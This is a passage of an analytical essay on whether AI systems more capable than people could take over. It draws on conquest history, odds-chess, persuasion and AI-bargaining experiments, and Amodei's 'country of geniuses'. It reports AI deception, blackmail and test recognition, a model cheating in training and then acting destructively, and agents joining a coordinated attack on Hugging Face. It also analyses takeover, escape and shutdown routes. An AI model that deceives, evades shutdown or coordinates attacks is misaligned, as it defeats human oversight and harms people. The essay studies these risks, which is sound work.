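People would be protected for as long as an AI system needed their cooperation. Adam Elkus argues in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023) that stories of AI takeover leave out what the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz called friction, the many ways other people and bad luck spoil a plan. Vladimir Putin, for example, planned the 2022 invasion of Ukraine with a small circle, and his informants told him what he wanted to hear. Elkus expects people to cheat and mislead an AI system too. He points out that Uber and Lyft drivers have already worked together to trick the companies' software into raising fares.

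But friction did not save governments that great powers wanted only to overthrow. An AI system that wanted people out of the way, and did not need them to work or obey, would be pursuing the kind of aim that strong states usually achieve. Guerrilla resistance might not help either, because it leaves farms and families within the enemy's reach and so depends on the enemy's restraint. Arreguín-Toft expects the stronger side to win when it abandons that restraint. Russia defeated the Muslim tribes of the Caucasus by 1859 after cutting down much of Chechnya's forest, where their fighters had hidden. Britain won its war against the Boers after putting Boer civilians in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died.

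Some of Truman's reasons for restraint would also apply to a machine. Any planner with 13 bombs would hesitate to start a war against an army that could overrun its allies. That caution disappears once the planner is strong enough. Truman's revulsion at killing children did not depend on how strong each side was, but an AI system would feel nothing like it unless its developers had managed to train it in.

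A stronger power's limited aims are hard to rely on for a similar reason. Britain left China's government in place partly because ruling the country would have needed a huge number of officials and soldiers. Direct rule would be much easier for an AI system that could copy itself into every office.

Catching up is the most hopeful possibility, because people can use AI themselves. Elkus notes that a scheming machine would meet people with machines of comparable power. Hanania, who says he has little confidence in his own argument, adds that each step towards world power is harder than the last, and that a slow takeover would give people time to build rival systems. The Soviet Union took four years to match the American bomb and Japan took about fifty to match Western navies, so people's chances of catching up depend heavily on how fast the leading system improves. They could copy its software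 or buy access to something similar. But Itō could come home from London understanding what his teachers knew, while people who rely on a machine that reasons better than they do could not always tell whether its answers were right.

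## Measured contests between AI systems and people, and between stronger and weaker AI systems

Historical cases such as the siege of Tenochtitlan happened only once, and the effect of any intelligence gap is hard to separate from the effects of weapons, disease and luck. Experiments with AI systems avoid some of these problems. A researcher can choose the size of the gap, give both sides the same task and count the results over hundreds of trials. These experiments also rely less on an analogy between human conquerors and AI, because at least one of the parties is an AI system.

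### Chess with missing pieces

Chess already has a scale for the gap. If one player's Elo rating is *D* points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

For a lead of 400 points the exponent is −1, so the expected score is 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. The stronger player should take about 91 points from 100 games. The formula also works backwards. A player who takes a share *S* of the points is performing this far above the opposition:

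*D* = 400 × log₁₀(*S* / (1 − *S*))

The best chess programs are so far ahead of people that games on equal terms reveal little. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs versions of Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network program, that start the game without a knight, a rook or a queen. The results below come from two of the project's posts, Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) and *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), and from Kaufman's comments in two forum threads, Blass's *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) and Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025). Most time limits also add a few seconds per move.

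| Missing piece | Time for each human player | Human opponents | Program's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 minutes | Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world | 8.5 out of 9 |
| Knight | 15 minutes | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | 15 out of 18 |
| Knight | Long (classical) game | Joel Benjamin, grandmaster | 3.5 out of 8 |
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 44.5 out of 59 |
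| Rook | 90 minutes | Players with an average rating of 2,166 | 22 out of 31 |
| Queen | 1 minute | Players rated above 3,000 on the website Lichess | 363 out of 446 |

In the two rook matches, the program did much worse when its human opponents had more time. In fast games against top grandmasters, it took 75 percent of the points, which corresponds to a lead of about 195 rating points. Its opponents averaged 2,714, so it played at a level of about 2,909 without a rook. In Jerusalem, where people had 90 minutes each, it took 71 percent against much weaker players, which puts it at about 2,321, nearly 600 points lower. The true drop may be smaller, because most of the Jerusalem players were aged 12 to 23 and were probably better than their ratings. The program moved at blitz speed throughout, so only the humans had extra time to think.

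Kaufman estimates that in slow chess the program would be evenly matched with a player rated 2,400 if it started without a rook, and with a player rated 2,600 if it started without a knight. The knight estimate rests on few games. If the rook estimate is right and the formula holds for such games, the best human players, rated about 2,800, would take about 91 percent of the points in slow games against the program without a rook, even though people almost never beat it on equal terms.

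When games are very short, people may lose to the program even when it plays without a queen. Its score in the one-minute games is equivalent to a lead of 256 rating points over some of the fastest players on Lichess. Kaufman says that even the best players need two minutes, or one minute plus an extra second per move, to come out ahead. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) put the program's rating without a queen between 2,000 and 2,700, depending on the time limit.

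Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's strongest fast chess players, drew a match of one-minute games in which the program played without its queen. In three-minute games, he lost 14–2 when it played without a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it played without a rook. Kaufman, in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, guessed that the knight match would have been about even with ten minutes plus five seconds a move. A reader found this hard to believe because it would make the extra time worth 338 rating points to Nakamura.

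The program makes up for missing pieces by keeping the position complicated, which gives its opponents many chances to go wrong. It avoids exchanges, since 8 pieces against 9 is closer to equality than 4 against 5. In Jerusalem, everyone who beat it at rook odds scored at least 97 percent on another program's measure of accuracy, and some people who scored more than 90 percent lost. The winners mostly found ways to simplify the game.

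The program also needed training for this task. Kaufman reports that the specially trained versions play far better from behind than a normal chess engine does, at least against programs trained on human games. A system's skill from an equal start is therefore an imperfect guide to what it could do when it starts at a disadvantage.

In a public challenge that had ended by March 2026, the program played without its queen and its opponents played without one knight. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at three minutes plus a second a move. Only one, the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, finished ahead, by 20–14. Others found it fairly easy to draw, and easier than winning, because the program usually accepted a draw by repetition when it was far behind.

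These results bear on Grace's doubt that any lead in intelligence will eventually outweigh any disadvantage. In chess, the lead is worth a definite amount of material, which shrinks when the weaker player has time to think. But the lead is also large enough to surprise experts such as Nakamura, who expected the missing rook to make much more difference than it did.

### Persuading strangers

An AI system that started without money or official position would need people's help, so its ability to persuade them matters more than its ability to play chess. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, compared AI systems from several companies with a range of human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The 6,923 people they tried to persuade didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. In the first three of four experiments, participants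 rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the pension age, from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The human experts were skilled and had reason to try hard. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also held a tournament among 1,154 members of the public to find naturally persuasive people, and hired canvassers from a fundraising company who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

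| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion beyond the control group (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

On average, debaters raised people's agreement about 8 points more than the control chat did, and AI systems raised it about 13 points more. No person's estimated effect was above the AI average. The best debater came within 4 points of it and was about 5 points ahead of the average member of the public. On this task, unlike in chess, AI's lead over the best human was still smaller than the range among humans.

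Coaching did little to close the gap. For about eight hours, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they used more facts and wrote longer messages, but their persuasiveness rose by only about a point, which could be due to chance.

Limiting the AI to roughly human message length and speed had a much larger effect: its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. The debaters had averaged 54 words a message and taken about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI had produced 294 words almost instantly. Under the limits, the AI also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the human and AI groups, those who made more such claims persuaded more.

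AI's lead therefore seems to come mainly from how fast it can produce relevant information, which is a capability gap but not obviously a gap in reasoning. This speed still matters outside the laboratory, where nobody has to slow the AI down. Some of the AI systems gave more accurate information than the human persuaders did, but others were far less accurate.

In the fourth experiment, which used real money, people talked for about ten minutes with either Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic, or one of 18 canvassers whose company had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. In the results published in June, the AI raised average donations by 17.2 pence over the control group and the canvassers raised them by 6.4 pence, which is the source of the claim that AI was nearly three times as effective. The AI's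 lead is clear, but the ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere between nothing and about 13 pence.

The effects weakened over time. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again, a median of ten months after the first two experiments and about five months after the others. Opinions had moved much of the way back, whether an AI or a person had changed them, and the researchers found no remaining effect on donations. Repeated conversations might sustain the effects, but nobody has tested that in this setting.

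The experiment also favoured the machine in some respects. Everyone had to type, whereas canvassers would normally rely partly on voice and manner. Nobody could paste in prepared text, and the human persuaders couldn't start a reply while waiting for a message. All the persuaders were strangers, so the results may not apply to a friend or a local politician whom people already trust. A £1 donation is also very different from a vote or a decision to hand over control of a company.

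An earlier model did less well against experienced debaters. In *This House Debates AI*, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took part in 100 formal debates against 20 people and won 51.2 percent of them. It ranked sixth of 21 on average performance. Comparing the two studies doesn't show how fast AI improved, because impressing judges in a debate and changing someone's mind in a private chat are different tasks.

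### Bargaining through unequal agents

People may also deal with more capable AI systems through weaker ones that act on their behalf. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude, its AI model, what they wanted to sell and buy and at what prices. Each had a $100 budget. AI agents then haggled for them without asking for approval.

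Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people. In two runs, a strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Employees exchanged the goods from only one run, an all-Opus market with 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total. They learned which run counted, and which models had represented them, only after answering a survey.

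For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was about an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. Opus also completed about two more deals per person than Haiku. It sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. The averages may overstate Opus's bargaining skill a little if it also found better trading partners.

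The people with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results from Opus and 11 preferred those from Haiku. That split could easily be chance, but the sample was also too small to rule out a moderate preference for Opus. All the participants worked for the company that makes both models, so they may have trusted the agents more than other customers would.

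Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. A person could therefore lose money because their model was weaker and be unable to recover it by giving better instructions.

Other experiments had similar results. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which simulated consumer sales, larger models got better deals as both buyers and sellers. When the buyer was always GPT-3.5, an old and weak model, the choice of seller changed the study's measure of price reductions by up to 14.9 percent. The choice of buyer made less difference. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had models bargain over supply contracts and found that more capable ones realised more of the possible gains from a deal. They were also better at avoiding contracts that would leave them worse off than having no deal.

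By contrast, among the Vanderbilt students who haggled over the price of tin, those with higher test scores got no better deals. This may be because the gap between a large and a small model is wider than the gap between two students. A better price also doesn't prove better strategy. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), models with information about the other side's preferences interpreted it accurately but didn't reliably get better deals. The opening offers largely determined the final agreements.

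An example from Project Deal fits this finding. Opus first asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers competed. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and accepted $35. If much of a stronger model's advantage comes from bolder opening offers, a weaker party could copy the tactic once somebody pointed it out.

Models have also judged their bargaining strength poorly. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) varied how good each side's alternatives were and how urgently it needed a deal. Models selling with poor alternatives and little time should have settled for less, but they still opened with extremely high prices. They also tended to concede more from strong positions than from weak ones. These were 2025 models, so newer ones may do better. A system that misjudges its leverage would be a poor conqueror, since Cortés had to know when he could threaten a city and when he needed its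 help.

### From short contests to long ones

A contest over land, money or office differs from all these experiments in ways that could help either side. Cortés recruited the Aztecs' enemies, which is roughly like winning over an opponent's knights, and a chess program can't do that. The program's opponent can't call in a friend or change the rules either. Odds chess therefore measures how much skill helps once the pieces are on the board, but not how each side gets its forces in the first place.

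The weaker party also had little chance to stay out of these contests. The chess players had agreed to play, the researchers paid people to chat, and Anthropic's employees couldn't intervene once trading began. Outside an experiment, people can close the chat, keep their old supplier or refuse to let a program trade for them. Being able to refuse protects them only if they can recognise a bad offer, which Haiku's users mostly couldn't do.

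Short contests may also miss small advantages that build up. Suppose two firms start out equal, and one gains 1 percent on the other in each round of business. After *n* rounds it is 1.01ⁿ times as large as its rival:

1.01¹⁰ ≈ 1.1

1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7

1.01⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 145

The first of these differences might not show up in a week of trading, while the last would amount to dominating the market. But an advantage grows like this only if the winner can reinvest its gains and the loser neither leaves nor catches up. Such growth shouldn't be assumed, since the early gains in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up faded.

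People also designed nearly all of these contests and decided who could take part. Evidence on how AI systems coordinate without permission comes instead from an accident. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to work in isolation had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined a coordinated attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

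The most useful next step would be to handicap AI systems in games more complex than chess. Researchers could have an AI system play a strategy game against teams of people for several months, with trade, alliances and the right to refuse any deal, and reduce the AI's starting share of the resources until it won only half the time. Repeating this with each new model would show whether better reasoning keeps making up for larger disadvantages or stops helping at some point. The human teams should be free to unite against the AI, since that is the obvious defence in a real contest and chess doesn't allow it.

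Games would still leave out slow factories, reluctant customers and the other bottlenecks of a real economy. A stronger test would give AI-run and human-run businesses different amounts of capital and let them compete for a year. Researchers would need to record how much human help the AI-run businesses received, and whether they gained by serving customers better or by exploiting partners who couldn't judge a deal. For safety, the test would also need to limit what the AI could do, which would exclude some routes to power.

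Project Deal could also be repeated over many rounds. After each round, the researchers would show people how much their agent had cost them and let them switch to another or hire a second model to check its deals. If the losses then disappeared, the original disadvantage would have come mostly from people not knowing about it. If the losses remained even when people knew about them and had help, that would be much better evidence that a weaker party can't protect itself by using AI of its own.

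## The "country of geniuses": what AI would have, and lack, that no human group did

In the January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines 50 million people appearing somewhere in the world around 2027, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. They take ten mental steps for every one that other countries take. A national security adviser has to tell the head of state what to worry about.

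The geniuses stand for copies of a single kind of AI model. Amodei describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and works alone on tasks for days or weeks. The computers used to train it could run millions of copies. He thought such a system might be one or two years away, though it could take much longer.

The adviser's first worry is that the country might be hostile and able to dominate the world through weapons, hacking, propaganda or manufacturing. If it obeyed orders, terrorists could use its geniuses, or a dictator or company that controlled it could seize power. A peaceful country could still cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth, much as Patel expects AI-run firms to win by ordinary competition. Its new technology could also destabilise societies unintentionally. Amodei thinks a competent adviser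 would probably call the country the most serious threat to national security in a century.

He writes that the country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to, and treats whether it would choose to as the key question. He also concedes that the analogy is imperfect, because the geniuses' motives could range from complete obedience to something strange and alien. Calling the copies a country raises another difficulty, because fifty million people who arrived together would presumably see themselves as a group, whereas most of the copies would be busy with separate jobs for separate customers. The adviser also needs to find out whether they would ever act as one country.

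### Speed, copies and coordination

Speed raises the danger, but how much depends on the kind of contest. Cortés spent ten months winning over the cities around Tenochtitlan. An enemy who thought ten times faster could have fitted the same deliberation into one month, but his messengers would still have had to walk. Hacking and financial trading involve almost no physical delays of that kind. A reader of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* imagined waking up for one day each month while everyone else carried on, and expected to feel overwhelmed after a few days awake. That is a speed ratio of 30 to 1, and Amodei's figures for AI range from ten to hundreds of times human speed.

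AI also has an advantage because it can be copied. Another reader of the post pointed out that a human expert takes 20 to 30 years to train, while an AI system might copy itself in seconds or minutes. When de Soto died in North America, his expedition lost everything he had learned in Peru, whereas deleting one copy of an AI system loses almost nothing. The number of copies depends only on the number of chips available to run them.

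But copying also helps people, because researchers can test the same system in thousands of invented situations before they trust it with a real one. Nobody could do that with a conquistador. Such testing works only if the system behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of his company's models, could recognise some tests as tests. When researchers altered the inner workings of a test model so that it treated a test as real, its behaviour got worse.

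Any human country of 50 million would contain rival parties, informers and people willing to change sides, and a sensible adviser would look for them. The adviser would find far fewer among copies that share a goal, for the same reasons that the copies cooperate well. Amodei makes a related argument against the hope that many AI systems would keep one another in check. Companies train their models in similar ways, perhaps from a very small number of base models, so the same fault could appear in all of them at once.

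Shared faults matter because they can make every copy fail at once. Suppose any mind has a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning out treacherous. Among 50 million separate people, there would be about 50,000 traitors and more than 49.9 million others to stop them. With 50 million identical copies, there is a 99.9% chance of no traitors and a 0.1% chance that all 50 million are traitors. The average is 50,000 either way, but the second population could produce a disaster that nobody is left to resist. Real copies fall between these two cases because their instructions and recent experience differ. Many of the agents that METR investigated joined the attack on Hugging Face, but many others didn't.

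### Motives without biology

Human conquerors wanted wealth, land and status, and most feared death. Atahualpa, for example, could work out that Pizarro wanted gold. People can't assume that an AI system has any of these motives, so its behaviour is harder to predict, though not necessarily worse.

Amodei rejects the view that AI will do what its makers ask, because tests have found deception, blackmail and cheating. He also rejects the standard argument that training inevitably leads AI to seize power. According to that argument, power helps with nearly every goal, so a system that practises enough different tasks will learn to seek power in all of them. Amodei thinks this is a vague idea about incentives mistaken for a proof. In his company's research, models seem to pick up a wide range of humanlike personalities from human writing instead of pursuing one narrow goal.

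His own fear doesn't depend on any one scenario. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in its training texts, or decide that people deserve extinction for how they treat animals. It might even conclude that it is in a video game and has to defeat all the other players. Delusions like these would be harder for a planner to bargain with than greed, even though they sound silly.

Grace doubts that most goals would lead to conquest. She gives the example of wanting some good romance, which controlling the universe would in theory help with, but which would take such an absurd amount of effort that she never considers it. She accepts that takeover would probably be easier for an AI system, and asks how much easier it would have to be before it became the best way to pursue an ordinary goal. Motive therefore depends partly on capability, because a wide enough gap between AI and humans could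 make conquest easy enough to tempt a system that would otherwise never have considered it.

An AI system wouldn't have the lasting need for workers that led the Spaniards to want Andean miners alive. Its lack of a body might not hold it back for long either. Amodei argues that it could take over existing machines such as self-driving cars, or design robots, and that people already do a lot for others they have never met. He is right that it wouldn't need a body to give orders. But a machine that can drive to a power station can't necessarily repair it, so the danger would rise once machines could do all such work.

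### What the geniuses would lack

The country of geniuses would live in data centres that people own and run on electricity that people supply. No human country has ever depended so completely on a potential enemy, and the adviser could recommend cutting the power on the first day. Being able to do so greatly lowers the danger while the systems are new, but it helps less once hospitals, banks and armies run on them, or if a copy has escaped to computers elsewhere. Money is another obstacle to shutting them down. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes Amodei calling AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation will find it very hard to restrain it at all.

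The geniuses also wouldn't own anything. Grace expects that AI systems usually won't receive wages, so the money from their work will go to their owners. A system that writes advertisements might slip in a little material that serves its own ends, but that is a slow way to gain influence. In her scenario of AI systems without rights, there is a constant risk that they will persuade people to hand them power by claiming to be an oppressed minority. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on persuasion have made this easier to believe since she wrote it in 2022. Some mamluks became sultans despite having begun as property, so a lack of legal standing lowers the danger only as long as people keep the law as it is and the AI can't get round it.

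They are also the nearest human precedent for a force trained by its future victims, but their trainers couldn't choose every word they read or look inside their heads. AI developers can do something like both. Amodei says researchers can now identify tens of millions of features inside Claude that match ideas people understand, and can turn some of them up to change its behaviour.

He still describes training as more like growing something than building it. In one experiment, his company told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated and, in Amodei's account, concluded that it must be a bad person and began to behave destructively in other ways. The researchers solved the problem by telling it to cheat whenever it could, since this would help them find flaws in the tasks. Humans' ability to train an AI that might oppose them is a real safeguard,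 but it is unreliable while the results of training are this hard to predict.

People would also have AI tools of their own. Grace argues that we should compare an AI system that acts for itself with people who use equally advanced tools. An AI artist would work much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one of late 2022, who could use an image generator. She thinks the independent system might keep three advantages. Some abilities may not be available as tools. A system that knows the final goal can fit each step to it. And an ability in one's own mind is quicker to use than a tool, just as people who are good at mental arithmetic can be quicker than people using a calculator. She expects this last advantage to matter in brief exchanges and much less in large, slow decisions.

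A commenter on her essay answered that if AI is better than a person, two AI systems working together will beat a person working with one AI system. Chess supports this view. In the early 2000s, people with computers could beat computers playing alone, but today a person adds very little to the best programs. But chess has fixed rules and requires no one's permission. A human partner may add a lot to tasks that require a signature or local knowledge.

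Giving people access to AI narrows the gap between them and machines, but it also helps those who want to do harm. Amodei points out that people able to start a plague have usually had years of training, a promising career and much to lose, so few of them have wanted to, while a disturbed loner who wanted to do it lacked the skill. An AI system that guided anyone through the work would remove this long-standing protection.

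### Alice, Bob and the Manhattan Project

All of this assumes that great intelligence is worth having. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an ordinary person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean, as well as furniture and electronics. His power comes from the intelligence of many people, most of them dead, whose discoveries others saved and passed on. He can also use banks and instant messages to coordinate with others, while Alice can hope for an occasional gathering of tribes at best.

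Grace infers that an AI system as smart as one human, left to itself, would achieve what Alice did: "A piece of rope after millions of lifetimes." If it had full access to modern society, being twice as smart would earn it a bigger share of the technology that everyone else can buy, not technology twice as good. She thinks people often confuse what a person can do with what a society can do. By her estimate, expecting a mind somewhat smarter than one person to make better weapons than the Manhattan Project did is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

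This is a good argument about a single system and a much weaker one about Amodei's country. A hundred thousand people working for three years make 300,000 years of work. Fifty million geniuses who think at ten times human speed do the equivalent of

50,000,000 × 10 = 500,000,000 years of thinking a year

which comes to 300,000 years in a little over five hours. They could do the Manhattan Project's thinking in an afternoon. Grace allows for this. She says that the outcome depends on the total amount of mental work AI systems do and how much of it serves their own ends. If they add up to slightly more than one von Neumann, they probably can't take over the world, and if they add up to a million human civilisations, they probably can.

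She also concedes a point that makes the story of Alice much less reassuring. Her best guess is that AI systems will easily do better than people at extracting information from humanity's stock of knowledge, and at coordinating. She notes that they couldn't learn everything by reading, since people pick up customs by copying one another, and a factory's owner benefits from what its builders knew even if nobody wrote it down. But she expects AI systems to be able to learn from these sources too, if people give them the same opportunities.

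### What intelligence can't hurry

Most of the hundred thousand people on the Manhattan Project weren't physicists. They built and ran the plants that produced uranium and plutonium, and no amount of thinking would have produced the metal without those plants. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay about the benefits of AI, Amodei borrows an idea from economics to describe such cases. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and extra pilots don't help once it has run out of planes. He suggests asking how much extra intelligence would help with a given task, and what would run short first.

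His list has five limits:

1. The outside world has its own speed. Cells take days to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
2. Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
3. Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead.
4. People get in the way, through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments.
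5. Physical laws are absolute. Nothing travels faster than light.

Amodei thinks intelligence would gradually find ways around all of these except the laws of physics, for example by inventing laboratory methods that replace slow experiments on animals. He points to CRISPR, a gene-editing technique that uses part of the bacterial immune system. Biologists had known about that part since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could edit genes with it. Delays like this come from a shortage of good ideas, and he thinks more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

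The political scientist Francis Fukuyama is much more doubtful. In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, he argues that a lack of intelligence isn't what limits economic growth today. A machine may design a better mousetrap, but somebody has to make it, and designers improve products by building them, watching them fail and trying again. He claims that no amount of superintelligence could replace this process with simulation. That goes too far, since engineers already use simulation in place of many physical tests, though they still test an aircraft before selling it.

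Fukuyama's better example is drinking water. An engineer at an AI company had suggested that advanced AI could soon provide clean water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replies that everyone already knows what a good water system looks like, but residents don't want to pay more, unions fear for jobs, shopkeepers don't want the streets dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In some cities, armed gangs buy water cheaply and resell it at extortionate prices. He thinks a superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles and still have no way to overcome them.

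But people have sometimes overcome it. In 1993 the water authority of Phnom Penh, Cambodia's capital, was losing about 70 percent of its water to leaks and theft. A new director, Ek Sonn Chan, installed meters and cut off powerful customers who refused to pay, and the losses eventually fell below 10 percent. He needed political skill, an official post, foreign money and a government that backed him. An AI system might match his skill, but it would have to get the rest from people.

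Software should be the easiest place for AI to escape such limits, because it requires no physical construction. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, including agents that work unsupervised, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and saved 180 percent more sets of changes, called commits. But they worked on only 50 percent more projects and released only 30 percent more finished versions.

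Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work that remains, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate how easily AI output can replace human effort at each stage, on a scale where zero means not at all, and get 0.25. A simplified version of their model shows what that figure implies. Let *A* be the AI-assisted work that reaches a stage and *H* the human effort there, with both starting at 1 and counting equally. Then

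output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. Doubling *A* alone raises output by 21 percent, and making *A* infinite raises it by only 26 percent, because human effort becomes scarce and further help from machines adds little. Doubling both *A* and *H* doubles output.

Customers were another limit. More new apps appeared in most of the four marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. Either many of the apps weren't very good or people hadn't found them yet. The study leaves out software that firms build for themselves, where the gains may be larger. Better tools may also need less checking.

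These limits apply most clearly to an AI system that is trying to build something people want. A system trying to disable a city's water supply wouldn't have to persuade the finance minister. Amodei similarly expects a well-behaved AI to respect human constraints and a badly behaved one to ignore them. The human bottleneck in software is also a safety check, because the person who slows down a release may be the only one who reads the code. Firms can release more without this check, so competition gives them a reason to drop it even if the AI applies no pressure.

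### Gorillas, elephants and gnats

The geniuses in Amodei's story are people, only cleverer. If the gap between AI and humans were wider than any between humans, the closest comparison would be with how humans treat other animals. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and the author of *Human Compatible* (2019), calls this the gorilla problem. According to Campanella (2024), the ancestors of gorillas also gave rise by chance to the line that led to humans about ten million years ago. The two species still share almost 98 percent of their genes, but humans developed much bigger brains and came to dominate the world. According to Information Matters, mountain gorillas almost died out in the 1980s and recovered to around 1,000 because people decided to protect them.

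Gorillas lost their forests because humans wanted farmland, timber and meat, though humans mostly had nothing against them. An AI system could likewise harm people without any hostility, by taking land or energy that they were using. The comparison fails in one important respect, because people design and train AI systems, whereas gorillas had no say in what humans became. Russell's own proposal relies on this difference. He wants developers to build machines that remain uncertain about what people want, so that the machines defer to people and accept correction.

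Grace answers the general argument by pointing out that animals of every level of intelligence survive, and that elephants have in no sense won against gnats. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* compares chimpanzees with leopards, a closer case. Chimpanzees are cleverer but don't rule leopards, which quite often kill them. The post's author knows of no general pattern in which the smartest animal in an area controls the rest.

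Humans haven't beaten gnats either, even with insecticides. Gnats are tiny, live almost everywhere and breed faster than anyone can kill them. People are much more like gorillas in that they are large and breed slowly, and they also depend on farms and power lines that are easy to find. The elephant example shows that an intelligence gap doesn't always produce control, but it gives little reason to think that humans would benefit from that.

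The leopards fit Vinding's view that culture, more than individual intelligence, set humans apart. A reader of the post summarised further evidence from *The Secret of Our Success*, by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. People are far better than chimpanzees at learning from one another, though chimpanzees are better at some games that reward unpredictable play. European explorers died in places where local people lived comfortably, because intelligence couldn't replace knowing how to find and prepare the food. Some isolated groups lost the ability to make boats when they became too small.

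Vinding applies his point about steps that happen only once to technology as well as abstract understanding, since people have already gone from harvesting no energy beyond their food to harvesting hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. He also quotes the technologist Ramez Naam, who argues that people can already use physics and game theory to describe the limits of even a computer the size of a solar system, while no chimpanzee could describe the limits of a human city. This is a fair reply to the claim that future AI would be incomprehensible, but such understanding would help less against a hostile AI, because anyone can learn the rules of chess and the theory behind a chess program and still lose to it every time.

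Domination doesn't require a step as large as the one from chimpanzees to humans, either. Steel helped the Spaniards defeat the Aztecs, who also had language, cities and technology that each generation improved. Accumulating knowledge faster, which one reader of the post thought was the only thing left for AI to do differently, could create a large gap. If one side gained ten years' worth of knowledge each year and the other gained one, the faster side would be three centuries ahead after about 33 years. Slow experiments would lengthen that time, and the slower side could catch up by copying, if it could understand what it copied.
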